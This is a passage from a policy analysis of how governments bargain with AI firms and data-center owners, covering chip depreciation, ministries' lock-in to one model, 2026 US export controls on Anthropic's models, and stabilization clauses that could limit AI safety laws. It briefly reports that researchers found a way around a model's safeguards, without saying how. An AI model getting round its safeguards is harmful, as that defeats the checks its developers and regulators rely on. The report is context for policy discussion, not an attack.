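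Most of this power is over the site's owners rather than the AI firm. Nscale and Aker own the Narvik site, so they would bear the extra charges unless their lease passed the charges on to Microsoft. Aker is Norwegian, so higher charges would also hurt a domestic company. OpenAI had so little invested in Norway that it could drop its own plans and still use computers there. A state that wants leverage over an AI firm, for instance to enforce safety terms, needs the firm to commit its own money through a deposit or a long lease.

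Seizing the site would bring in much less than seizing an oil field, because chips age quickly. Suppose the site's chips earn $300 million in their first year after running costs, and a third less each year after that as newer chips appear. Suppose also that the state could earn only half as much from them without the owner's engineers and software. With δ = 0.9, seizure is worth the following, in millions of dollars.

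| When the state takes the chips | Value to the owner | Value to the state | Yearly payment that prevents seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When new | 750 | 375 | 38 |
| After one year | 500 | 250 | 25 |
| After three years | 222 | 111 | 11 |

The state would also get the building and its grid connection, which last for decades. These are valuable if another tenant brings chips, as Microsoft did at Narvik. But a tenant would probably hesitate to put $3 billion of chips into a building the government had just taken from someone else.

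Because chips lose their commercial value within a few years, the owner must keep deciding whether to buy more, and each decision restores some of its bargaining power. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies staged their investments inefficiently so that they would have something new to offer when a host government pressed them. A data center's owner gets the same protection without planning it. The host state is strongest just after a delivery of new chips and weakest just before the next one. If it pushes too hard, the owner will send the next chips to another country.

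The state can have sunk costs too, such as grid extensions and years of forgone tax revenue. It may also have told voters that the project would make the country independent. The World Bank notes that a commercial developer facing local opposition can move abroad, whereas a government that has based its claim to sovereignty on building data centers can't. Johor, the fastest-growing data center hub in Southeast Asia, already faces a backlash from residents. A government with this much at stake may make further concessions to rescue the project.

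The best time for a host state to bargain is usually before construction. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that AI firms' competition for large sites with good power connections has given American regions more leverage than they had five years ago. The three recommend that regions trade fast permits for computing time at universities, research partnerships and training. New Jersey offers AI companies up to $250 million in tax credits if they invest a similar amount in the state's technology sector.

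But Goetzel and colleagues also find that most deals are still one-sided, and that officials often take the first offer because they fear missing out. Their most impressive examples, Microsoft's training and research programs in Wisconsin, did not come from a single negotiated deal. The evidence that regions can use scarcity to win binding promises is therefore limited, though they lose little by asking for them.

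### When the ministry depends on the firm

Researchers have found that Vernon's idea worked poorly for companies with hard-to-copy technology. Eden and colleagues cite Stephen Kobrin's 1987 finding that manufacturers did not seem to lose bargaining power after investing, particularly in high technology. Sushil Vachani's study of foreign companies in India from 1973 to 1985 found that those with more advanced technology were better at protecting their position over time. Such companies can keep offering the host state something new, which gives it a reason to keep treating them well.

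Thomas and Worrall disagree in part. They expect the host state's returns to rise over time in manufacturing too, unless an especially strong factor works against this. Frontier AI firms have such a factor in their control of the model, the updates and the staff who understand them. A state that took over the firm's local office would get only office equipment.

The Mexican car industry is a closer precedent for access deals than any oil project. Mexico's bargaining power was greatest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter its market. Once they had set up, the carmakers' power grew over time because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them and the promise of more technology kept the government interested.

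A ministry that adopts one firm's model can expect a similar shift in bargaining power. Its staff learn how to word their requests to it, its contractors write software around it, and its auditors approve procedures that mention it by name.

Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost $30 million in new software, testing and training. Spread over a three-year contract, that is $10 million a year, so the current supplier could double its price before the ministry gained by leaving. Before the ministry depended on the model, the supplier would have lost the sale by charging any more than its rival.

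Now suppose the ministry spends $1 million a year to run a tenth of its work on the rival's model. Because its staff know both systems, switching would cost only $6 million, and the supplier could raise its price by no more than $2 million a year. The second model is low-cost protection against larger increases, though it looks wasteful in an annual budget. The World Bank similarly recommends using several suppliers at each level, from chips to models, and making sure their products work together. It warns that mixing technology from different countries can bring compatibility problems and conflicting rules, so a small state may have to settle for two suppliers of models and one of cloud services.

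Thomas and Worrall's condition also applies with the roles reversed. A firm that exploits a ministry gains G now but risks losing T, the future profit from that government and from any others that hear about it. A firm that expects to sell to governments for 20 years therefore has a strong reason to behave well. This incentive is weaker when the customer is too small for the firm to miss its business, or when the firm is short of money or about to be sold.

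Britain should consider negotiating the right to take prompts, test results and records of corrections to another supplier while Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK is still new. A firm gives up little by granting this right at the start, but the right becomes much harder to obtain once officials have forgotten how to do the work without the assistant.

### The firm's home government

A ministry can lose access to an AI model even when its supplier wants to keep serving it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

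The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for all customers. The administration meant to cut off foreign governments too, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain got no exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

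The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Officials, however, thought the danger serious enough to keep the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

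On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a complaint from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan: "No law. No process. No oversight." The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

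In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could use new models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI firms now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, and the administration calls participation voluntary. The administration finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign ministries therefore had no public rules for judging when they might lose access again.

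Vernon's idea fits these events better than it fits most data centers. By June 12, Anthropic had already spent the money to train its model, and each week without customers gave rivals time to catch up. The US government could stop the sale, so it didn't need to run the model itself. Anthropic also had no outside body to appeal to quickly. By the time the controls ended, it had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, prompt warnings about failed safeguards and a large allocation of compute. Some of these promises extended earlier work, and the government might have obtained part of what it got anyway. But no foreign government got comparable promises, and most could block only sales in their own market.

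American control over models and chips also weakens Vernon's fourth premise, because a country that seized an American data center could lose access to both. If Paltseva and colleagues' findings carry over to AI, this protection from seizure should make firms quicker to invest abroad and less willing to share the gains. The effect on sharing is uncertain because their evidence concerns troops and oil fields. Even so, a host state should not count on its share rising after construction the way oil producers' shares did in the 1970s.

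The home government's power is limited because a threat loses its force once it is carried out. Thomas and Worrall describe how the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 for nationalizing oil distribution facilities. Sri Lanka then had nothing further to lose, and it nationalized nearly all the rest. Similarly, a country that has lost access to American models might move its public services to Chinese ones and be slow to return. Stamos made a related point when he argued that the Fable order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

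No contract with an AI firm can stop the firm's home government from issuing such an order, so a ministry needs to be able to keep working during one. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, longer than an office that pays pensions every week could have waited. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June, which suggests that keeping every important service able to run on the previous model is a cheap precaution. For services that people can't do without, the ministry should also have an open-weight model on computers it controls, and should switch to it for a day each year to check that it works. The contract can require the firm to help with both precautions and to refund fees for any days lost.

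## Stabilization clauses and the freedom to pass safety laws

Companies that expect a host state to change the rules after they have committed their money usually ask for a stabilization clause, a contract term that protects them from later changes in the state's law or compensates them for those changes. Oil companies have used these clauses since the 1930s (Mansour and Nakhle, *Fiscal Stabilization in Oil and Gas Contracts*, 2016). For decades they wanted them mainly as a defense against nationalization, but newer clauses can also cover taxes, wages, pollution and safety. A government that signs a broad clause may later have to choose between exempting the company from a safety law and compensating it for the cost of complying.

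### Freezing, economic equilibrium and hybrid clauses

The standard classification comes from *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (Shemberg 2008), a study for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, and the UN's special representative on business and human rights.

| Clause | Full form | Limited form |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | No new law applies to the project | New laws of certain kinds, often on tax, do not apply |
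| Economic equilibrium | The company obeys every new law, and the state makes up the cost | The state makes up the cost of some laws only, or only above a set loss |
| Hybrid | After any new law, the state restores the company's position with compensation or an exemption | The same, but for some laws only, or only above a set loss |

A state can compensate the company for the cost of a new law by paying cash, lowering its taxes, letting it charge customers more or extending the contract. An extension costs the treasury nothing now, but it binds a later government to the contract for the added years. Some equilibrium clauses require the two sides only to negotiate in good faith.

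Courts in many countries would probably refuse to enforce a freezing clause, because a government generally can't sign away its legislature's power to make laws. But the investor may still be able to claim damages, because many contracts send disputes to investor–state arbitration, where an international tribunal hears foreign investors' claims against states. In *Methanex v. United States*, the tribunal held that a fair and non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A stabilization clause can count as that promise, so a state that agrees to one may have to compensate the investor for a law it could otherwise have passed without paying.

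Shemberg found no published case in which a company had won compensation in this way for a new social or environmental law. A few years later, Wolters Kluwer's *Investments in the deep freeze* also identified no public ruling on a freezing clause that limited public-interest regulation. But companies can use the clauses without going to a tribunal. A lawyer for investors told Shemberg that investors often kept to the standards in force when they signed. A ministry with few inspectors may not notice that a company is ignoring the new law. A company can also point to its clause when it asks for a weaker rule or a delay.

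### What Shemberg counted

The debate over these clauses and human rights began in 2003, after BP published its contracts for a pipeline through Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey. Most investment contracts were secret, so almost nobody outside the industry knew how common the clauses were. Shemberg collected 76 contracts from the 1990s and 2000s, along with 12 model contracts that governments used as starting points for negotiations.

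Most of the contracts came from private law firms that the IFC approached, two of which it paid. To protect their clients, the firms supplied only the relevant clauses and each project's region, industry and decade. A lender and two campaign groups provided the other contracts. One of the groups offered 25 from a single country and industry, and Shemberg picked one at random so that they would not dominate the sample. The sample is good evidence of the terms companies and states were signing but weak evidence of how common those terms were, because it was not random overall and included only contracts available in English.

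Two findings have attracted the most attention. Five of the six contracts with full freezing clauses were for mining projects, and no contract from an OECD country (here, a rich, industrialized one) had a freezing or hybrid clause. However, the sample contained no oil, gas or mining contracts from OECD countries, so the second finding may reflect the industry more than the country. Regrouping Shemberg's counts makes this easier to see.

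| Clause | Oil, gas and mining, outside the OECD | Other industries, outside the OECD | Other industries, OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freezing | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Limited freezing | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Full economic equilibrium | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Limited economic equilibrium | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 8 |

Outside the OECD, 14 of the 18 oil, gas and mining contracts had a freezing or hybrid clause, compared with four of the 50 contracts in other industries. If OECD countries used such clauses at the lower of these two rates, a sample of eight contracts would contain none about half the time. The absence of freezing clauses in OECD contracts is therefore weak evidence that rich countries refuse them.

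The wording of the limited equilibrium clauses is better evidence of a difference between countries. In OECD contracts, these clauses almost always covered only laws that discriminated against the investor, though sometimes the parties also shared the cost of laws aimed at the project. Investors paid to comply with general laws, and often with safety laws even when these singled them out. Outside the OECD, only two of the 22 limited clauses applied only to discriminatory or arbitrary measures. Seven covered any law, as long as the investor's loss reached a minimum amount.

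One contract for a metals smelter froze all laws for 50 years, gave the investor an option to add another 50, and charged no tax except a 1% royalty. A Latin American power project renewed its 1990s contract in the 2000s but kept the original starting date for environmental law. The investor could therefore claim compensation for rules that were already about ten years old at renewal.

Later work has concentrated on taxes. Mansour and Nakhle reviewed laws and oil contracts in 19 developing countries and Mexico, and found that all but Trinidad and Tobago explicitly offered some fiscal stability. They also say the clauses burden tax offices. Under a freezing clause, officials must apply the tax law from the year each company signed. An equilibrium clause creates more work, because officials must calculate each company's tax under both the old and new laws to work out the compensation.

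Official advice has moved sharply against the broad clauses. The OECD's principles for extractive contracts, adopted in 2020, tell governments that they may not need to offer stabilization, and that any they do offer should be limited to key fiscal terms and a fixed period. *Evolving Standards on Stabilization* (2025), from the intergovernmental mining forum IGF, proposes wording that would bar officials from stabilizing any non-fiscal law. It would allow fiscal stabilization only if the company proves a commercial need, and the guarantee would hold only if the company had told the truth about its project. But many old contracts will run for decades, and governments have also increasingly put stabilization promises into national mining and investment laws, according to IGF's *Stabilization*.

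### The case for stability

Because of the obsolescing bargain, investors want a promise of stable terms before they build. Lenders often care even more, because in a common form of project finance they can recover their money only from the project's own revenue, which a new tax or an expensive new rule can wipe out. Some people Shemberg interviewed gave the example of a law requiring advanced pollution controls, which might cost an old plant more than it could earn. They believed that much of the world would get no foreign investment without stabilization clauses.

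The evidence for that last claim is weak. According to Mansour and Nakhle, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Nigeria and Angola attracted oil companies without offering stability clauses, because companies expected to find oil there or trusted the government. Norway, where the state took 78%, kept its tax terms the same while oil prices ranged from $15 to $100 a barrel. A clause matters more for a country with unproven geology and a poor reputation, because it has little else to offer.

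It is also uncertain whether the clauses work. Most of the industry experts Mansour and Nakhle consulted thought governments generally respected them, but a minority thought companies would be unwise to rely on them. The experts also noted that a company that takes a government to arbitration may have little future in the country. Companies therefore usually threaten a claim to get a compromise. The threat can be serious for a state. IGF reports a growing number of disputes over these clauses, including one that led to an award of more than $2 billion against Nigeria.

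### Wells's objections and the price of insurance

Louis Wells, the Harvard professor whose case for progressive oil terms appeared earlier, has long urged governments to resist stabilization clauses. In CONNEX's collection, he points out that investors would not get this protection in their home countries, and that investment treaties already protect foreign companies against discrimination and broken promises. If a government must agree to a clause, he wants it shorter, narrower and clearer than the one he examines, from a contract between an African state and a multinational company.

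That clause entitled the company to have its "overall economic position" restored if new laws "materially" reduced its benefits. It covered every kind of law for the life of the contract. Wells asks what "materially" means, and what happens if a tax rise accompanies another change that helps the company. The company could also claim compensation for any tax increase while keeping the gain from any tax cut.

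This led to a dispute, which Wells illustrates with simplified figures. The tax rate was 50% when the company signed. The government cut it to 25% and later raised it to 35%. The company argued that 25% had become the standard, and went to international arbitration to claim compensation for the increase. On an annual profit of $100 million, it would have paid $50 million in tax under the original deal, $25 million after the cut and $35 million after the increase. It was claiming compensation for the extra $10 million a year, although it would still pay $15 million a year less than under the original deal.

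The government won, but the international case cost it money and took up a lot of its officials' time. It could have avoided the dispute with a sentence fixing 50% as the permanent point of comparison. A fairer clause would also give the state a share of the benefit when a change in law helps the company. More than a quarter of the equilibrium contracts in Shemberg's sample did something like this, but none of the freezing or hybrid ones did.

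Wells also suggests that a state should charge for stability as an insurer would, by offering a frozen tax rate slightly above the current one. Chile did this. Mansour and Nakhle report that foreign investors there could pay the ordinary rate of 35%, which might change, or a fixed 42% for ten years, or 20 for large investments. On taxable income of $100 million, the guarantee cost $7 million a year. A company that didn't mind risk would buy it only if it expected the ordinary rate to average more than 42%, for instance if it thought an immediate rise to 49% was more likely than not.

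Charging for a stability guarantee also helps the government find out whether a company needs one, because a company that turns it down has shown that it can manage without it. This is a much better test than asking the company's lawyers.

### A safety law that costs $20 million a year

Suppose an AI firm signs a 15-year agreement to run its models in a host state's data centers and supply the state's public services from there. Five years later, the legislature requires independent experts to test every advanced model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid. The tests cost the firm $20 million a year, or $200 million over the rest of the agreement. The table shows who pays each year, in millions of dollars.

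| Clause | Must the firm run the tests? | Firm pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Full freezing | No | 0 | 0, but nobody tests the models |
| Full economic equilibrium | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| Limited equilibrium that excludes safety laws | Yes | 20 | 0 |

The freezing clause requires no payment from the state, but the public bears the risk of an untested model. If the state still wants the tests, it has to persuade the firm to run them voluntarily, and the firm can ask for more than $20 million because it is entitled to refuse. Under a full hybrid clause, the firm could ask for either an exemption or the money, and a ministry short of cash would be tempted to grant the exemption.

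A "limited" clause can still be expensive for the state. It might cover every law but compensate the firm only for costs above $5 million a year. The state would then pay $15 million of the $20 million, three-quarters of what it would owe under a full clause.

Even without a stabilization clause, the state may bear some of the cost of a new law through its tax system. The OECD's principles recommend that companies deduct the cost of obeying new laws like any other project cost. If a firm pays tax at 25% in the host state, deducting a $20 million compliance cost saves it $5 million in tax, so the firm bears $15 million and the state $5 million. This is a reasonable way to share the cost, although the deduction is worth little to a firm that books its profits elsewhere.

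The full equilibrium clause makes a government consider what its laws cost, which is a good argument for it. If the tests prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, they aren't worth $20 million, and a government that has to pay for them will probably drop them. But if they prevent $50 million of harm, the same government may still drop them, because only the $20 million appears in its budget. A firm that gets all its money back also has little reason to find a cheaper test or build a model that needs less testing. Only about 37% of the equilibrium contracts and model contracts in Shemberg's sample explicitly required the investor to keep such costs down. A government can get most of the clause's benefit by publishing an estimate of a law's costs and the harm it would prevent before legislating, without promising to pay anyone.

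The exclusion for safety laws needs careful drafting. A 1997 contract from Kazakhstan, quoted by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, excluded from its stabilization clause health, safety and environmental laws that were consistent with international standards and applied without discrimination. The lawyer Lorenzo Cotula has criticized the reference to "international standards" as ambiguous. That wording would be weaker still for AI, because a state may need to require a test before any international body has agreed on one.

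The word "discriminatory" is also risky. A mining safety law usually applies to dozens of mines, some of them locally owned. A law on the most advanced AI models might apply to three companies, all foreign, and only one of them might have a contract with the state. That firm could argue that the law singles it out. Two of the OECD contracts in Shemberg's sample treat a law as discriminatory only if it has both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. An AI agreement should use the same test, and should list testing, incident reporting, security and inspection among the subjects on which the state remains free to legislate.

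Under Britain's model contract for privately financed public projects, investors must absorb the cost of any law that the government had already drafted or proposed when they signed. A government that plans to regulate AI could therefore publish its proposals before signing a contract. This would make it much harder for a firm to claim later that the law was a surprise.

### The closest equivalents in AI

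No published agreement with a frontier AI firm appears to freeze safety law. The memoranda with Britain and Australia are not legally binding. The full terms of the largest hosting deals are not public, so they could contain such a clause. Several laws and treaties already give firms some of the protection that such a clause would.

Argentina's investment scheme, RIGI, comes closest to a traditional stabilization clause. According to Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026), a project company admitted to the scheme keeps for 30 years the tax, customs and currency rules that were in force when it applied. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Investment Promotion Regime Extended and Enlarged* gives a minimum investment of $200 million and lists technology among the sectors that benefit. Bianchi reported for Reuters that Sur Energy's planned data center in Patagonia would use RIGI.

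This freeze is limited and would not cover a law on testing AI models. The guarantee would also belong to the company that builds the data center, not to OpenAI, which would only be a customer. But if Argentina decided in 2035 to fund AI inspectors with a new tax on data centers, a project admitted earlier could argue that it didn't have to pay. Brauch, Toledano and Aceveda (2022), in *Allocation of Climate-Related Risks in Investor–State Mining Contracts*, noticed the same gap in mining, where a fiscal clause can block a carbon tax. They recommend an explicit statement that the government may pass climate laws without compensation, even if these take the form of a tax. A host state could reserve the same right for levies that fund AI safety.

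India's tax holiday until 2047, which according to *AI's Political Impact* also covers data center operators, is further from a stabilization clause because it removes a tax, while a fiscal freeze keeps the tax at its present level. Suppose a company would have come anyway, earns a taxable profit of $100 million a year, and faces a 25% tax rate. A holiday costs the state $25 million a year from the start. A freeze costs nothing until the rate rises, and only $5 million a year if it rises to 30%. Mansour argued in earlier work that, for resource projects, fiscal stability can attract the same investment as a tax holiday for less lost revenue.

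India's tax holiday doesn't stop it from passing AI safety laws or entitle anyone to compensation for them. It could even help enforce them if India made the exemption depend on obeying safety rules as they change. The danger is that 20 years of tax-free operation creates a group of companies with a strong interest in keeping the government friendly, and that the lost revenue leaves the government with less money for inspectors.

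Some trade agreements restrict safety law more directly. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each government from requiring access to the source code of software from the other two countries, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. A law that made every AI developer hand over its training code before launch could break this rule. The $20 million testing law probably would not, because experts can test how a model behaves without seeing its code.

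The exceptions are fairly wide. A regulator or court may demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided it guards against leaks. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying a model can ask for whatever it likes. General exceptions also cover measures necessary to protect life and health, and governments can invoke their essential security interests. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also lets governments require changes to source code so that software complies with the law.

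Neither agreement mentions model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A firm might claim they count as source code, though they aren't instructions a programmer wrote. Governments should settle whether weights are covered in future agreements, because an inspector investigating a dangerous model may need the weights more than the code. The bans have no end date and protect every firm based in another member country. In both respects they go further than a contract with one investor. But a firm can't use them to claim damages. Its home government has to bring the case, and the usual penalty is the loss of trade benefits.

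Data center contracts also contain change-of-law terms, but these mostly cover laws other than AI safety laws or assign the cost to someone other than the state. Of the 32 power contracts in Shemberg's sample, 30 had an economic equilibrium clause, and half of those clauses were full. If a state signs such a contract for a new power plant that will supply a data center, it may have to pay when it tightens pollution rules for the plant. A lease can divide the cost of new laws between a building's owner and its tenant. If Norway required stronger security at Narvik, for example, the lease might determine how Microsoft and the owners split the cost, but the Norwegian state would owe nothing under it.

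The US Congress came closer to freezing safety law than any of these contracts has. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Such a ban differs from a stabilization clause because Congress could repeal it at any time without compensating anyone.

### Whether such clauses would do more harm in AI

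Mining rules change too. Brauch and colleagues describe a uranium contract in Malawi whose ten-year equilibrium clause has no exceptions and would let the company claim compensation for the cost of new climate laws. But a state that freezes its mining law usually keeps some rules on explosives, dust and waste that engineers have developed over a century. Many states have little or no law on advanced AI, and the tests that a model will need in 2036 may not exist yet, so a freeze would leave these states with almost nothing for the length of the contract.

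The speed of AI development also makes delay more valuable to the firm. A mining company that uses its stabilization clause to postpone a rule on waste dams for two years will eventually have to fix the same dam, but an AI firm that postpones a testing rule for two years may have replaced the model by then. The public would then have used an untested model for as long as it was in service.

It also makes little sense for a state to sell insurance against safety laws, as Chile did against tax increases. A tax rate can't exceed 100%, and both sides can look at decades of past rates, but nobody can estimate what AI safety laws will cost in ten years. A firm that expects strict rules would gladly pay a modest premium, and the state would have to cover the unknown cost of reducing dangers that the firm understands better.

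The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because many countries can regulate the same AI model, while a waste dam is regulated mainly by the country it stands in. If Chile exempted a firm from testing, the firm might still have to run the tests for the European Union, and Chileans would get most of the benefit. An AI firm also needs less compensation than a mining company, because it can spread the cost of testing across countries. If ten countries accept the same $20 million of tests, the cost is about $2 million per country.

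The host state is much harder to replace as the regulator of the data center, because no other government can easily send inspectors to check who enters the building or whether someone could steal a model's weights. Freezing its security rules would therefore do more damage than freezing its rules on model tests. A freeze in the country where the firm develops its models could do the most damage, since other governments may see a model only after it is finished.

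AI firms can fairly reply that governments may also pass hasty, badly designed laws when a technology is changing quickly. A host state can address most of this concern without stabilizing its safety law. It can give firms several months to comply except in emergencies, accept equivalent tests from other countries, and compensate a firm for laws that deliberately single it out. Scheduled review clauses can cover larger changes.

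A broad stabilization clause is probably a worse idea in AI than in mining, but the rule of stabilizing only a few taxes for a limited time carries over well. This guarantee should usually go to the companies that own the data center, because they have most of the sunk costs. At Narvik, Nscale and Aker might reasonably want a fixed electricity tax until they have repaid their lenders. An AI firm that rents space there and can move its models elsewhere has a much weaker claim to such a guarantee.

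In an access deal, the government may need a stabilization clause more than the firm does. The firm can usually change its prices, its rules on permitted uses and the model itself, while the government can't easily leave. The government could ask the firm to keep the original terms for three years, or to pay any costs the government incurs if the terms change. The clause should still let the firm fix security flaws and block dangerous uses, for the same reason that a state should stay free to pass safety laws.

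## Renegotiation and scheduled review

Both sides can agree to change even a contract with a stabilization clause, and over 30 years they usually find reasons to. Suppose a mining contract sets a royalty of 3% and the government wants 5%. If the government asks and the company agrees, they have renegotiated. If the government bills the company for 5% without the company's agreement, it has breached the contract. If it cancels the licence and gives the mine to a state company, it has expropriated the mine. If the contract requires both sides to reconsider the royalty in the tenth year and they do so, that is a periodic review.

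Voluntary renegotiation, coerced renegotiation and expropriation can be hard to tell apart in practice. A company that accepts 5% because the police are holding its managers signs the same sort of amendment as one that accepts willingly. A tax that leaves a mine worthless can count as expropriation even if nobody has seized anything.

### How often contracts change

The best-known evidence on renegotiation comes from roads, water systems and power companies, not mines. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), a World Bank study of Latin America, found that renegotiation was common and that companies asked for it more often than governments. Later figures from the International Transport Forum cover the region's public-private partnerships, in which a company builds or runs a public service.

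| Sector | Share of contracts renegotiated | Average time until renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 87% | 0.8 years |
| Transport | 78% | 0.9 years |
| Electricity | 41% | 1.7 years |
| Social services | 39% | 1.2 years |
| All sectors | 68% | 1.0 years |

A year is too short for conditions to have changed much in most of these projects. Some companies probably won with offers they never expected to keep, knowing that a city would not want to look for another water company 12 months later.

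Governments ask for changes too. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2005) studies government-led renegotiation in 307 water and transport projects in five countries. It separates changes that benefit both sides from those that only move money between them. The public doesn't always lose from renegotiation. A Global Infrastructure Hub study of 146 infrastructure projects in several regions found 13 renegotiations that raised the price users paid and ten that lowered it, six of them in Brazil.

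The Latin American percentages are a poor guide to how often mining contracts change, because different parties tend to seek changes in water and mining contracts. A water company sells to local voters at a price the government controls, so it has to ask for renegotiation whenever its costs rise. A copper mine sells abroad at the world price, and the usual reason to reopen its contract is that the price has risen and the government wants more.

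They may be a better guide to access deals, in which a firm also supplies a public service that officials come to depend on. Suppose one firm offers a ministry a model for $10 million a year over five years, and a rival offers one for $8 million a year. The rival would save the ministry $10 million at the quoted price, but if it wins and then gets the price raised to $12 million after the first year, the ministry pays $56 million instead of the $50 million the first firm offered. A ministry can discourage such offers with a contract clause that lets the losing bidders compete again if the winner asks for a higher price in the first two years.

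### Whether companies can now refuse

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that governments have lost much of their power to reopen natural resource contracts. A government could once demand better terms fairly easily if prices rose, a deposit turned out to be very rich, or its predecessor had signed a bad deal. Investment treaties now let many foreign companies refuse and take the government to arbitration. Sauvant and Wells conclude that governments must get the first contract right, including terms for events that might happen later.

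Companies have often brought claims under these treaties. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had counted about 1,100 known treaty claims by the end of 2020 and about 1,400 by the end of 2024. Many of these had nothing to do with renegotiation. The count also excludes claims brought under a contract alone and cases where a government dropped a demand because it feared a claim.

Reformers have mostly tried to change investment treaties. Global Solutions Initiative (2026) wants to overhaul the system because claims over energy investments are increasing and can lead to very large awards. *Reforming Investment Contracts* (Del Rosario Lago, Sarmiento and Nikièma, 2026) points out that this effort has largely ignored contracts. A finance minister can't rewrite a treaty alone but can decide what goes into the next contract.

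A treaty usually lets the company claim money but not keep the mine. How much this protects the company depends on whether it would win and whether the state would pay. Suppose a new tax would cost a company $300 million over the remaining life of its mine. The company has a 60% chance of winning the full amount in arbitration, and each side would spend $10 million on lawyers.

| | Company's expected award | Company's loss if it fights | State's gain if it fights |
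|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration available | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| State pays half of any award | 90 | 220 | 200 |
| State pays in full | 180 | 130 | 110 |

Both sides do better by agreeing on any transfer to the state between $200 million and $220 million if the state would pay only half of an award, or between $110 million and $130 million if it would pay in full. Arbitration therefore reduces what the state can get from a renegotiation but does not eliminate it. These figures exclude the harm to the state's reputation with other investors.

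### Venezuela, Liberia and Mali

In 2007 Hugo Chávez's government told the foreign companies in Venezuela's heavy-oil projects to accept minority stakes in joint ventures with the state oil company, which would hold at least 60%. Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP agreed. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took over their stakes. Venezuela had no investment treaty with the United States, but both companies had put Dutch companies into their chains of ownership and used Venezuela's treaty with the Netherlands.

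ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in a contract case in 2018 and another $8.7 billion in a treaty case in 2019, twelve years after Venezuela's takeover. By 2025 it had collected only a small part of the money. ExxonMobil won much less, and an annulment committee later cancelled most of its $1.6 billion treaty award. Chevron kept its minority stakes and put up with unpaid debts and American sanctions, but by 2024 its ventures were producing about a fifth of the country's oil.

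Sauvant and Wells are right that a company can refuse new terms, and ConocoPhillips's arbitration awards show how expensive a refusal can be for the state. But companies that refused had to leave the oil behind, and most accepted worse terms instead. Chevron's decision to stay in Venezuela looks better now than it did for much of the time since, because it could easily have lost everything it kept there.

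Liberia got a better contract without threatening to seize any assets. In August 2005, a transitional government signed an iron ore agreement with Mittal Steel, a few months before an elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, took office. The agreement gave the company control of a railway and a port, and a five-year tax holiday that it could extend. Mittal could also set the price at which it sold ore to its own affiliates, which let it decide how much profit Liberia could tax. Sirleaf's government reopened the deal, and the two sides signed a new version in December 2006. The new version left the railway and port with the state, removed the tax holiday, and required Mittal to price its ore as if it were selling to an unrelated buyer.

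Mittal could have refused, since the contract provided for international arbitration. But it had barely begun to invest and wanted to work in Liberia for decades, and Global Witness had published an embarrassing report on the agreement. The new government also had good advisers and strong donor support. Liberia therefore had bargaining power before the company had sunk its money, earlier than the obsolescing bargain predicts. A government that inherits a bad AI contract should likewise ask for changes quickly, before its ministries depend on the service.

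Mali used much harsher methods. It passed a new mining code in 2023 that allowed the state a larger stake and higher payments, and wanted existing mines to follow it. The Canadian company Barrick, which owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex, said its older agreements protected it. Mali detained four of its employees in November 2024 and blocked its gold exports. Barrick began arbitration in December. In January 2025 the government seized about three tonnes of gold and Barrick stopped mining, and in June a Malian court put an administrator in charge.

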